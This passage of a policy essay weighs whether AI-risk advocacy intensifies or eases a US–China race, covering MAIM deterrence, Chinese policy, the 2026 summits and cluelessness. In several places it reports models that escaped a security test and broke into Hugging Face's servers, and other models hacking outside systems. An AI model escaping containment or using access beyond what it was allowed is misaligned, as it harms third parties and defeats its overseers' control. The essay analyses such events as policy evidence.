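If the rival does not know what the leader is doing, no pair of definite choices is stable. A leader that expects no sabotage will sprint, which makes the rival want to sabotage. The leader then prefers to hold back, and the rival then prefers to leave it alone. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, with the leader sprinting 30% of the time and the rival sabotaging 75% of the time. The rival therefore sabotages a leader that was holding back in about 53% of cases (0.7 × 0.75).

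If the rival can instead see the leader's choice first, it attacks a sprint, because −3 is better than −10, and leaves a restrained leader alone. The leader therefore holds back, because 0 is better than −2, and no attack occurs. The payoffs are the same in both versions, so good observation makes MAIM stable here, and a more destructive threat would not replace it. This strengthens Hendrycks and Khoja's case for inspections, but it also makes Arnold's doubts about observation more serious.

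Even a stable arrangement might not last. According to a comment on Delaney's review, if training becomes three times cheaper each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $4 million in five years. A government could then hide the project far more easily. Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a way to gain some years until states can build something easier to verify.

Those years could be valuable for safety research, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a risk that grows the longer deterrence lasts. Each state would want AI systems that strongly favour it and police its rivals, and training for those traits might make the systems more inclined to seek power for themselves. This is speculative, but it is a reason not to assume that states would always use a delay to make AI safer.

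### Data centres as targets

Hendrycks and Khoja's best defence against the charge of feeding the race is that the danger predates their strategy. Intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it as part of their job. In 2023, two years before MAIM was named, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time that countries enforcing a halt to AI should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

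Events in 2026 support them further. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in September that Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were still offline months after Iran had hit them. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN story, describes the attacks as part of Iran's effort to answer military force with economic pain. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) gives another reason, that the sites served the American military as well as civilian customers. Neither explanation involves superintelligence, so governments did not need MAIM to see data centres as targets.

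The attacks also show that damage to a data centre can last for months. But they are poor evidence that MAIM would work between great powers, because Iran was already at war and struck countries without nuclear weapons.

A published framework could add a reason to attack in peacetime. It could restrain racing by lowering the reward for a sprint, but only among governments that accept its account of the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that in any such system somebody may not have been informed. Its supporters therefore have to persuade Beijing and Washington that superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world. In the race models, that belief raises enmity and makes competitors less careful. A government that accepted the warning but thought it could hide or defend its project would have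 more reason to sprint than before.

The United States could instead fortify its data centres, conceal its progress and promise massive retaliation for any sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney call this alternative risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. American officials who learn from a paper how vulnerable their AI projects are may fix the vulnerability, which would remove the conditions that MAIM depends on.

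The CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, tells policymakers that they "must put this strategy into action". The public mostly heard a message of restraint, and Fortune (2025) presented the strategy as a warning against an all-or-nothing contest. Some people in the safety community read the strategy differently. *Superintelligence strategy a pragmatic path to doom* objects that the regime of hacking and physical attacks amounts to a hot war, yet Hendrycks and his co-authors call a moratorium "aspirational, but not a viable plan".

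Hendrycks and Khoja see threats as a step towards an agreement, because wary rivals would not accept a halt unless they could detect and stop violations. Mutual vulnerability might give them a reason to build inspection systems. Two of the RAND critics would probably prefer to seek inspections without first threatening sabotage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the changes that steadied the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack first. But MAIM's supporters warn against making a country's own AI projects harder to sabotage, so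 governments could not fully follow both approaches.

As of December 2026, no American or Chinese official appears to have publicly endorsed MAIM, and neither government has announced a red line for automated AI research. This is only weak evidence that they have not adopted either idea, since states keep plans for sabotage secret. Hardly any Chinese analysis of MAIM has been published. Hendrycks and Khoja write that we "should assume" Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. That is a prudent assumption for a military planner, but Delaney observes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. If that is right, China has little reason to threaten American projects to ensure its survival, and MAIM does not yet describe the relationship between the two countries.

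## China's aims and its reactions

How much harm American advocacy can do by fueling an AI race depends on China's aims and on how its leaders react to American rhetoric. If China is not racing to AGI, advocacy could start a race, but if it already is, advocacy can at most make it race somewhat faster. If China's leaders ignore American rhetoric, advocacy has little effect on the race, whatever their aims.

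Some made-up numbers show how unequal these cases are. Suppose that a Chinese sprint to AGI would add 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and speeding up an existing sprint would add 1. A funder puts the chance that China is not racing but could be provoked at 50%, that it is already racing at 30%, and that it ignores the advocates at 20%. If the advocacy has a 5% chance of provoking a sprint in the first case and a 20% chance of speeding one up in the second, the expected harm is

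0.5 × 0.05 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.31 points.

About four fifths of this comes from the chance of starting a race. The critics' case against the advocates therefore depends on China both holding back for now and paying close attention to what Washington says.

Beliefs about China's aims also figure in arguments over American AI policy. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) writes that people he talks to about AI safety often argue that the United States should slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. He adds that people around the AI industry often tell him they are not China experts and then use claims about China to defend American strategy.

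### Diffusion before AGI

China's most comprehensive AI policy, the AI+ Initiative, is a plan to use AI across the economy. Transformer compares it to the 2015 Internet+ plan and finds no mention of AGI or superintelligence in it. The initiative's most urgent aims are to boost growth and cope with the country's demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI only to say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The state planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed whole economies without giving one country lasting dominance.

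The absence of AGI from a plan for spreading AI through industry is weak evidence against a state sprint to build it, since the plan could leave AGI out and a secret project would not appear there anyway. The government's handling of China's chips is better evidence. China has perhaps a tenth of the world's AI compute, divided among competing companies, so a state sprint would almost certainly have to pool it. Transformer reports no concerted move to pool it.

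Chinese developers also spend much less than American ones. Transformer notes that Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, since Alibaba can pay for AI from its other businesses, but the gap itself is not in doubt.

Some prominent Chinese scientists also expect AGI to arrive by a different route. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think that AGI must be embodied, meaning able to act in the physical world. Zilan Qian, the critic of export controls mentioned earlier, told Thompson's readers that Chinese researchers in general tend to imagine AGI emerging slowly through robotics, while Americans imagine it arriving suddenly through software. People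 who expect slow progress have less reason to fear that a rival's lead of a few months will be decisive.

It is much harder to say why China chose diffusion. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on compute would make little sense for companies with fewer chips and less money. If she is right, the chip controls may be holding back a sprint that China would otherwise have tried, which is the opposite of what critics fear. If the government simply prefers diffusion, lifting the controls would not start a race. The record is not enough to tell the two explanations apart, because the controls began a month before ChatGPT came out, so China has never been able to buy any chip it liked while knowing what chatbots could do.

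### The fiction that could come true

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a US–China race to a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". In the passage that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, he notes that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He finds the stronger forms of the story almost only in the West, and thinks that the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies. The fiction is dangerous because people act on it. If Washington drops safety rules and gives up on cooperation because it believes in the race, Beijing may see this and conclude that it has to sprint too, which would make the false story true.

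He does not deny that the two countries compete over AI, and Chinese writers openly say that they do. Zhou Li (周力, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on AI development and global order, writes that every major country treats AI as a way to seize the high ground of future development. But Zhou writes about factories, energy and open models as much as frontier research, and does not suggest that whichever country gets AGI first will rule the others. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment makes a similar distinction in his interview with Thompson. He thinks the prisoner's dilemma between the two countries is real, but doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, and says that nuclear security specialists find that idea very hard to accept.

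Evidence that China is still not racing also weakens the claim that another think-tank report would provoke it to start. Americans have talked about an AI race since 2017, and the US has restricted China's access to chips since 2022. In November 2024 a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, and a year later the US president compared his own science programme to the original Manhattan Project. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 still promised only to "explore" AGI.

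Ó hÉigeartaigh could reply that a government may ignore a story for years and then suddenly act on it. According to The Cairo Review in 2025, officials in Beijing knew about the idea of a decisive strategic advantage but had probably not thought through its implications. If so, their calm so far shows little about how they will behave once they have thought them through. Even if China did sprint in 2027, it would be hard to tell whether American rhetoric was to blame or China was just responding to how good the models had become.

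### What the companies want

The evidence that China is not interested in AGI has weakened, mostly because of what its companies say. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build it. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026, in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appears devoted to AGI. Chinese researchers are also publishing more on what they call "L5" AI, which would direct its own improvement without people. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

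Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who calls himself an outlier for taking these ambitions seriously, thinks that Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers. In his view, they let American companies deal with the hard problems of alignment and security, and expect to build on the results. If this is right, Chinese companies speed up mainly in response to new American models rather than American essays. They may also be skimping on safety research because they think American companies are doing it, rather than out of hostility.

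Wanting to build AGI is also different from expecting it to decide the balance of power. *Trump on superintelligence* reports one observer's impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. A company with that belief wants a product as good as its competitors' and has no special reason to fear coming second by three months. The observer warns that such views can shift quickly, as they have in the West.

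The state's own behaviour is harder to interpret. It shows that the government takes AI very seriously, but not necessarily that it is pursuing AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite the Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of investment, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. China also has a national chip fund, and Sheehan himself calls AI "far and away" the technology that the government cares most about. But the bank could lend to robot makers and hospitals as well as to AGI laboratories, and the travel advice may be meant to protect ordinary trade secrets.

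China's armed forces are interested too. The congressional commission's staff listed military use among the purposes of China's AI investment. The Cairo Review replies that the companies with China's best models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. That is weak evidence against military use, since an army can download an open model. But a military could use AI for drones and faster command systems without any interest in AGI, and no evidence of a military AGI programme has appeared so far.

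### Official warnings about losing control

During 2026, China's official language changed most clearly on the dangers of AI. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a security test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a commentary titled *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?") (Zhong Yan 钟言, 2026). It described loss of control as a risk that more and more people consider real, but rejected any halt to development and blamed the American habit of leaving AI to the market.

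In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six main risks from AI. One was a threat to the security of the political regime, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) suggests that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart, well before any AI acts by itself.

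An essay in *Qiushi* on 16 November went further. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and could even threaten human survival, Qing wrote. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some other readers thought it might be the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some took the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely to mean a burst of progress.

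The passage is one sentence in a long essay. It ends a list of risks that includes deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and is meant to show that no country can manage these risks alone. The essay calls for firm red lines and AI that always stays under human control, but not for slowing down. It also recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, because the rival blocs disagree too much to reach a general agreement. Cooperation on the danger to human survival would therefore come only after those subjects. Eleven days later the journal's website (求是网) published the same passage again in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which suggests that the journal stood by it.

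Western warnings seem to have contributed to this language. Zhong Yan retells Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips, and quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI escapes control completely. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translates a Chinese state-media report on three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) adds that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of these risks. So at least some of the message about shared danger reaches China. In the race models, this kind of advocacy makes restraint more attractive to both sides.

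### Who cites the Americans, and for what

Much of what people say about China's reactions is inference by Americans. The direct statements are fewer and mostly more modest.

The fullest set of Chinese reactions is to Dario Amodei's essay of September 2026, which called for a global slowdown and for continued limits on chip sales to China. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, quote his warning that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". They also report that he said a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. The foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. Xinhua's official English version, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), also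 reports Guo's call for open and inclusive development of AI. The state-run Global Times acknowledged that the essay looked on the surface like a plea for global safety, but called it a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China.

Amodei warned about both shared danger and China in the same essay, and Chinese critics responded mostly to the warning about China. They accused him of bad faith but did not say that China would now speed up.

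*Qiushi* comes closest to an official statement that American controls have damaged cooperation on safety. Without naming the United States, Qing Yuan's essay, which also warns about human survival, accuses "certain countries" of issuing round after round of export controls and treating everything in AI as a security matter. As a result, the essay says, trust between the major powers keeps falling, and work on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment can hardly move forward. This is a convenient claim for a Party journal to make, and it did not mean that Beijing refused to talk, since Trump and Xi discussed AI that same week.

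Chinese writers criticise national-security framing itself. Both *Qiushi* pieces contain the same sentence opposing the spread of "national security" into AI and putting one country's security above another's. Zhou similarly describes the United States as treating AI as a national-security tool and building huge computing projects to keep its lead, then presents China as the country that shares its models. These writers use American framing to make China look better rather than to argue for a crash programme.

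According to a second-hand remark from the 2025 Shanghai conference, the US AI Action Plan had made it very hard to argue for guardrails in China. This suggests that American race talk weakens people in China who already wanted more caution when they argue for it domestically, which could matter a great deal over time. But it is a single remark, and nobody has shown that a particular Chinese safety rule failed because of such talk.

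In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote on a personal blog that, with every company pressing ahead, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too" (translated in Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu especially did not want Anthropic to control AGI, and gave this as a reason for choosing DeepSeek and staying there. Liu compared that prospect to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, the fear that motivated Szilard in 1939. Prominent Chinese media covered the post sympathetically, and DeepSeek neither endorsed it nor asked Liu to take it down.

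Zhang plausibly connects the comparison to Amodei's attacks on the Chinese system. But Liu's stated worry is that a few companies will keep the best AI for themselves, and Liu distrusts OpenAI for the same reason. Someone could hold this view without knowing about export controls. The "arms race" in the post is also largely commercial, since other companies' models would soon write the same code if Liu slacked off.

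According to Zhang, political analysts in Beijing read the same blogs and papers as their American counterparts, but look for the real motives in company accounts and opinion polls, and tend to suspect a coordinated plot against China. At a conference in Seoul in summer 2026, Zhang explained to a Chinese attendee that Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead because he thinks AI will be enormously powerful. The attendee could hardly believe that Amodei had no other motive. Zhang also reports that Chinese engineers used to assume they shared their American colleagues' hopes for the technology, and are now angry that some of those colleagues see themselves as fighting a new Cold War.

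If Zhang is right, warnings about AGI may convince Chinese readers that Americans are hostile without convincing them that AGI will decide the balance of power. That would make cooperation harder, but a belief in American hostility would not by itself make a government start a crash programme.

Other claims about China's reactions are inferences. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back, a reading that fits the Global Times editorial well. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks, from what she takes to be Beijing's perspective, what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to frontier compute. The Cairo Review goes furthest, suggesting that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed that American companies were close to AGI, a claim that no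 Chinese source supports.

In his complaint about the chip bans, which IT Brief New Zealand quotes from an American debate, Liang treats them as an obstacle rather than a spur. No Chinese official appears to have publicly cited *Situational Awareness* or the congressional commission's 2024 report as a reason to speed up or drop safety talks. Officials might say such things only in private, but Beijing has been quick to blame Washington in public for other things.

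### Telling a reaction from a plan

If China sped up its AI development after an American provocation, that would not prove the provocation was the cause, because China's government had its own plans for AI before most of the provocations. The following observations would help show whether China was reacting to the United States or following its own plans.

| What to look for | If China is reacting to the United States | If China set its course at home | Evidence by December 2026 |
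|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of new AI programmes | Soon after American moves | On the usual planning calendar | AI+ and the Five-Year Plan fit the calendar; mineral restrictions closely followed American controls |
| Reasons in documents meant for officials | American threats and AGI | Growth, ageing and industry | Public plans give domestic reasons; internal ones are unknown |
| Response when Washington relaxes | China relaxes too | Little change | Beijing held up purchases of the H200 after Washington allowed them |
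| Use of compute | The state pools it after American moves towards a state project | Companies keep their own | No sign of pooling |
| Progress in other favoured technologies | AI pulls ahead of fields that Washington left alone | They grow together | No good comparison exists |
| Safety testing by companies | Less of it after hostile statements | It follows competition and domestic rules | Nobody has measured it |

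Some rows are ambiguous. Beijing could be reluctant to buy the H200 because it has long wanted its own chips or because of what it learned from the earlier controls. The timing of the Five-Year Plan is weak evidence of the reasons for its contents, since the plan was due anyway and officials could still have written their fears of the United States into it.

Pooled compute would be the most informative sign, because it would be expensive, hard to hide completely and of little use for diffusion. If China began taking chips from its companies for a single AGI project shortly after Congress funded an American one, and Chinese officials cited American actions as the reason, the critics would have a strong case. If China did so after a Chinese company showed that its models could improve themselves, with no new American move, advocates would bear much less responsibility.

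## Warnings that led to talks or restraint

Warnings about AI can also make rivals more careful. If two governments both believe that a race could end with nobody in control, each has a reason to hold back even if it distrusts the other. The events of 2026 are a fair test of this. Within a few months, leading AI developers publicly asked for a way to slow down, and the American and Chinese presidents set up talks on AI risk.

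### Calls for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, employees of the main American AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and they named no rival country.

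On the first day, 1,134 AI staff signed a letter asking the US for a way to pace AI (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The letter followed a security incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026).

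In mid-September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave that incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

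1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and provide for controlling the pace of frontier AI development.

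Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed a slower race. A slowdown could help the leading company, which is a good reason to let somebody else set the rules, but the danger is still real.

### The Washington summit

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi had already agreed to launch intergovernmental talks on AI. Fudan University (2026) welcomed this as a more pragmatic approach to AI, while the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought the promise of the new channels was uncertain. On 21 July, a week before the employees' letter, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that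 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side.

"We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on 8 September, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The report, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged both sides to discuss pacing anyway.

After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, using Trump's preferred name for the technology. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

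Neither side accepted a binding limit on training or releasing models. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) found no definition of an incident in the White House's fact sheet. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear what the two sides would tell each other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

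The presidents also sounded different. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, while Trump wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as opposition to guardrails. Xi's phrase committed him to very little, since people in China use "loss of control" to mean many things. Trump's administration had been stricter than he sounded. The Center for American Progress describes a secret system that amounts to licensing for American frontier models, and says the government kept Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks. According to the Washington Examiner, the administration pressured Anthropic because of a hacking incident linked to China. Fear of a rival therefore led to more caution at home in at least one case, a possibility the race models leave out.

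Five days after the state dinner for Xi, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a domestic agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies would monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of it. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulation. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

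### What the November meeting produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The only new agreement anyone has described is about weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Bessent as saying neither country should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

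The evidence for this agreement is Bessent's own account. The Chinese summary of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for human control, but does not mention a military agreement. More than a week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how it would work. The agreement builds on a narrower pledge from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

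Neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's mentions an exchange of testing methods. Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

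Both countries also stayed out of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

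### Credit by the same rule as blame

Advocates who want credit for the talks have to show what would have happened without their advocacy, and so do critics who blame them for the chip controls.

Some evidence suggests that warnings about AI can lead to talks. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) says that statements by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI helped create the conditions for the September summit. The Business Times reports that Trump and Xi used the summit to jointly address, for the first time, warnings from Silicon Valley that AI could threaten humanity.

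The timing suggests that the employees' letter and Amodei's essay don't deserve a large share of the credit for the talks, though. Trump and Xi agreed to hold them two months before the letter and four months before the essay. The Biden administration had also held talks with China on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. Both governments wanted calmer relations in 2026 because of trade, and CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reports that Bessent discussed the two subjects together just before the summit. Some sort of AI dialogue was likely anyway. Years of earlier warnings may have contributed to Trump and Xi's agreement in May, but nobody has traced how.

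The incident channel probably owes more to the incidents. The Center for American Progress thinks that the shock of the OpenAI and Anthropic cases helped to bring the two sides to the table. A channel for reporting accidents is also a natural response to accidents, whereas the letter's signers had asked for tools to pace AI development, which neither government has agreed to build. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a channel by the end of 2026 was 0.7 with that year's warnings and 0.6 without them. The advocates' share is then

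(0.7 − 0.6) / 0.7 = 1/7,

compared with the third that they got for the chip controls in the earlier example. The evidence is weaker here too. Former officials have told reporters who designed the chip controls and where those people came from, but no comparable account of the incident channel seems to exist.

Giving the advocates a seventh of the credit may be a little unfair. Without people who could explain why the Hugging Face break-in mattered, officials might have treated it as an ordinary hack. If the channel needed both a frightening incident and somebody to interpret it, the advocates deserve more.

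The White House accord is the strongest example of restraint that the warnings may have brought about. Trump signed it about two weeks after Amodei's essay, and Amodei himself points out that its outside auditors resemble his embedded evaluators. But recent hacking incidents may also have prompted the accord, which calls for companies to stop their models hacking into other people's systems. Three signatories had recently disclosed such incidents. The administration also already favored self-policing, which American officials had suggested for both countries' AI companies before the summit.

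Many of the people giving the warnings also build the technology, and the fast progress that alarmed governments in 2026 came largely from the signers' own companies. An Anthropic or OpenAI researcher who takes credit for a warning should therefore weigh that credit against anything they did to make the warning necessary. This does not apply to think tanks that build no models.

### Projects that need no enemy

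Amodei signed the employees' letter and wrote the September essay, but the two make different arguments. The letter's signers treat competition as a trap for every company and country. The essay also warns about a Chinese lead, and Chinese critics responded mostly to that part. An essay that Anthropic published in May 2026 goes further, describing an "authoritarian triumph" achieved with American compute. Its argument depends on China being the threat, so funding this kind of writing carries some risk of intensifying the race.

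Verification research tries to address the mistrust between the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the two countries that would limit the computation used to train a model and track AI chips to check compliance. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026), from the newsletter amodo, compares such tools to those that made nuclear agreements possible between countries that did not trust each other. This research achieves little until governments want an agreement, and it has to overcome China's suspicion of American chip tracking.

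An incident channel requires much less. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese power stations, Beijing might mistake the attack for an act of war, and a quick, credible warning could prevent retaliation. The channel would reduce the danger of war without slowing either country's AI development. It works only if someone answers, however, and the Center for American Progress concedes that earlier hotlines between the two countries have a mixed record.

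Scientific dialogue could change what each side believes about the danger. Helen Toner, who now runs CSET, suggests that Americans influence China by honestly showing what they observe and what they are doing about it. The Center for American Progress proposes starting with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident. It also wants both countries to publish their research on aligning and controlling AI. It argues that the United States might gain from publishing even if China does not, because Chinese developers could use the results to make their own models safer. However, some methods for controlling a model also make it more useful, so publishing them could speed up a competitor.

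These projects are less likely to intensify the race than advocacy that names a rival, but their designers cannot control how Beijing interprets them. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed American interest in AI talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand, and expected tighter controls to follow.

### Talks as a cover for racing

Those commentators were right about the controls. The Commerce Department tightened the chip rules three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count the new curbs among the tests of the détente. Bessent said after the meeting that American companies needed to keep their lead. Amodei's plan also combines coordination with China and continued export controls. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the Americans want China to slow down while the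 United States stays ahead.

Americans can find grounds for the same suspicion. Before the September talks, Chinese state television said the United States should first investigate companies such as Anthropic, make them disclose more about how they identify risks, and require outside audits. Those demands would mostly burden the United States, which is ahead in the race. The Center for American Progress replies that much of this is happening anyway, since several states are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028.

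Joining talks is poor evidence of good faith because a government that was racing would join them too. Suppose that an observer thinks a government equally likely to be sincere about restraint or to be racing in secret. If a sincere government would certainly attend and a racing one would attend nine times out of ten, attendance raises the chance that it is sincere from 50% to only

1 / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 53%.

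Suppose that a sincere government would let foreign inspectors into its data centres 60% of the time, and a racing one 10% of the time. Letting them in would raise the chance that a government is sincere to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered a concession that large.

Talks could do harm if one side treated the other's attendance as proof of restraint and became less vigilant, or if officials used the talks to delay rules at home. There is little sign of the first danger so far, since Bessent and the Chinese commentators remained openly suspicious. The incident channel is useful even to two governments racing as hard as they can, because each would want to know whether an attack on its networks came from the other government or from a model that nobody was controlling.

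## The argument that race effects cancel out

A funder who has weighed the evidence about chips, China and talks may still not know whether a particular project would worsen the race or ease it. Some people think that this ignorance settles how to treat the race effect. They argue as follows:

1. Nobody can tell whether the project will worsen the race or ease it.
2. The two outcomes are therefore equally likely, and the harm in one is as large as the benefit in the other.
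3. The expected race effect, which is the average of the possible effects weighted by their probabilities, is therefore zero.
4. The funder should therefore judge the project by its direct benefit alone.

This is the symmetry argument. Its conclusion would be convenient for the funder of the chip grant, who could stop worrying about Beijing's reaction and consider only the number of chips. If the second statement is true, the rest follows. But inferring it from the first needs support, because the first is about what people know and the second is about how likely and how large the effects are.

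### Simple and complex cluelessness

In philosophy, a person is clueless about an act when they cannot tell whether its unpredictable consequences will be good or bad. *Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) distinguishes simple from complex cluelessness and argues that unpredictable effects cancel out in expectation only in the simple kind.

Her example of simple cluelessness is someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Stopping slightly changes the timing of the rest of both their journeys, which delays or hurries other people. One of those people may conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds changes which child it is. Everything that child goes on to do is a consequence of the decision to stop.

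These effects do not fade with time, and they do not actually cancel out. If an act had 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be one unit good or one unit bad, the total would be about 80 units from zero on average, far more than the good of one safe crossing.

The expected effects do cancel, though. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her. We have no reason to think either story more likely, so we should give them equal probabilities, and they make no difference to the choice.

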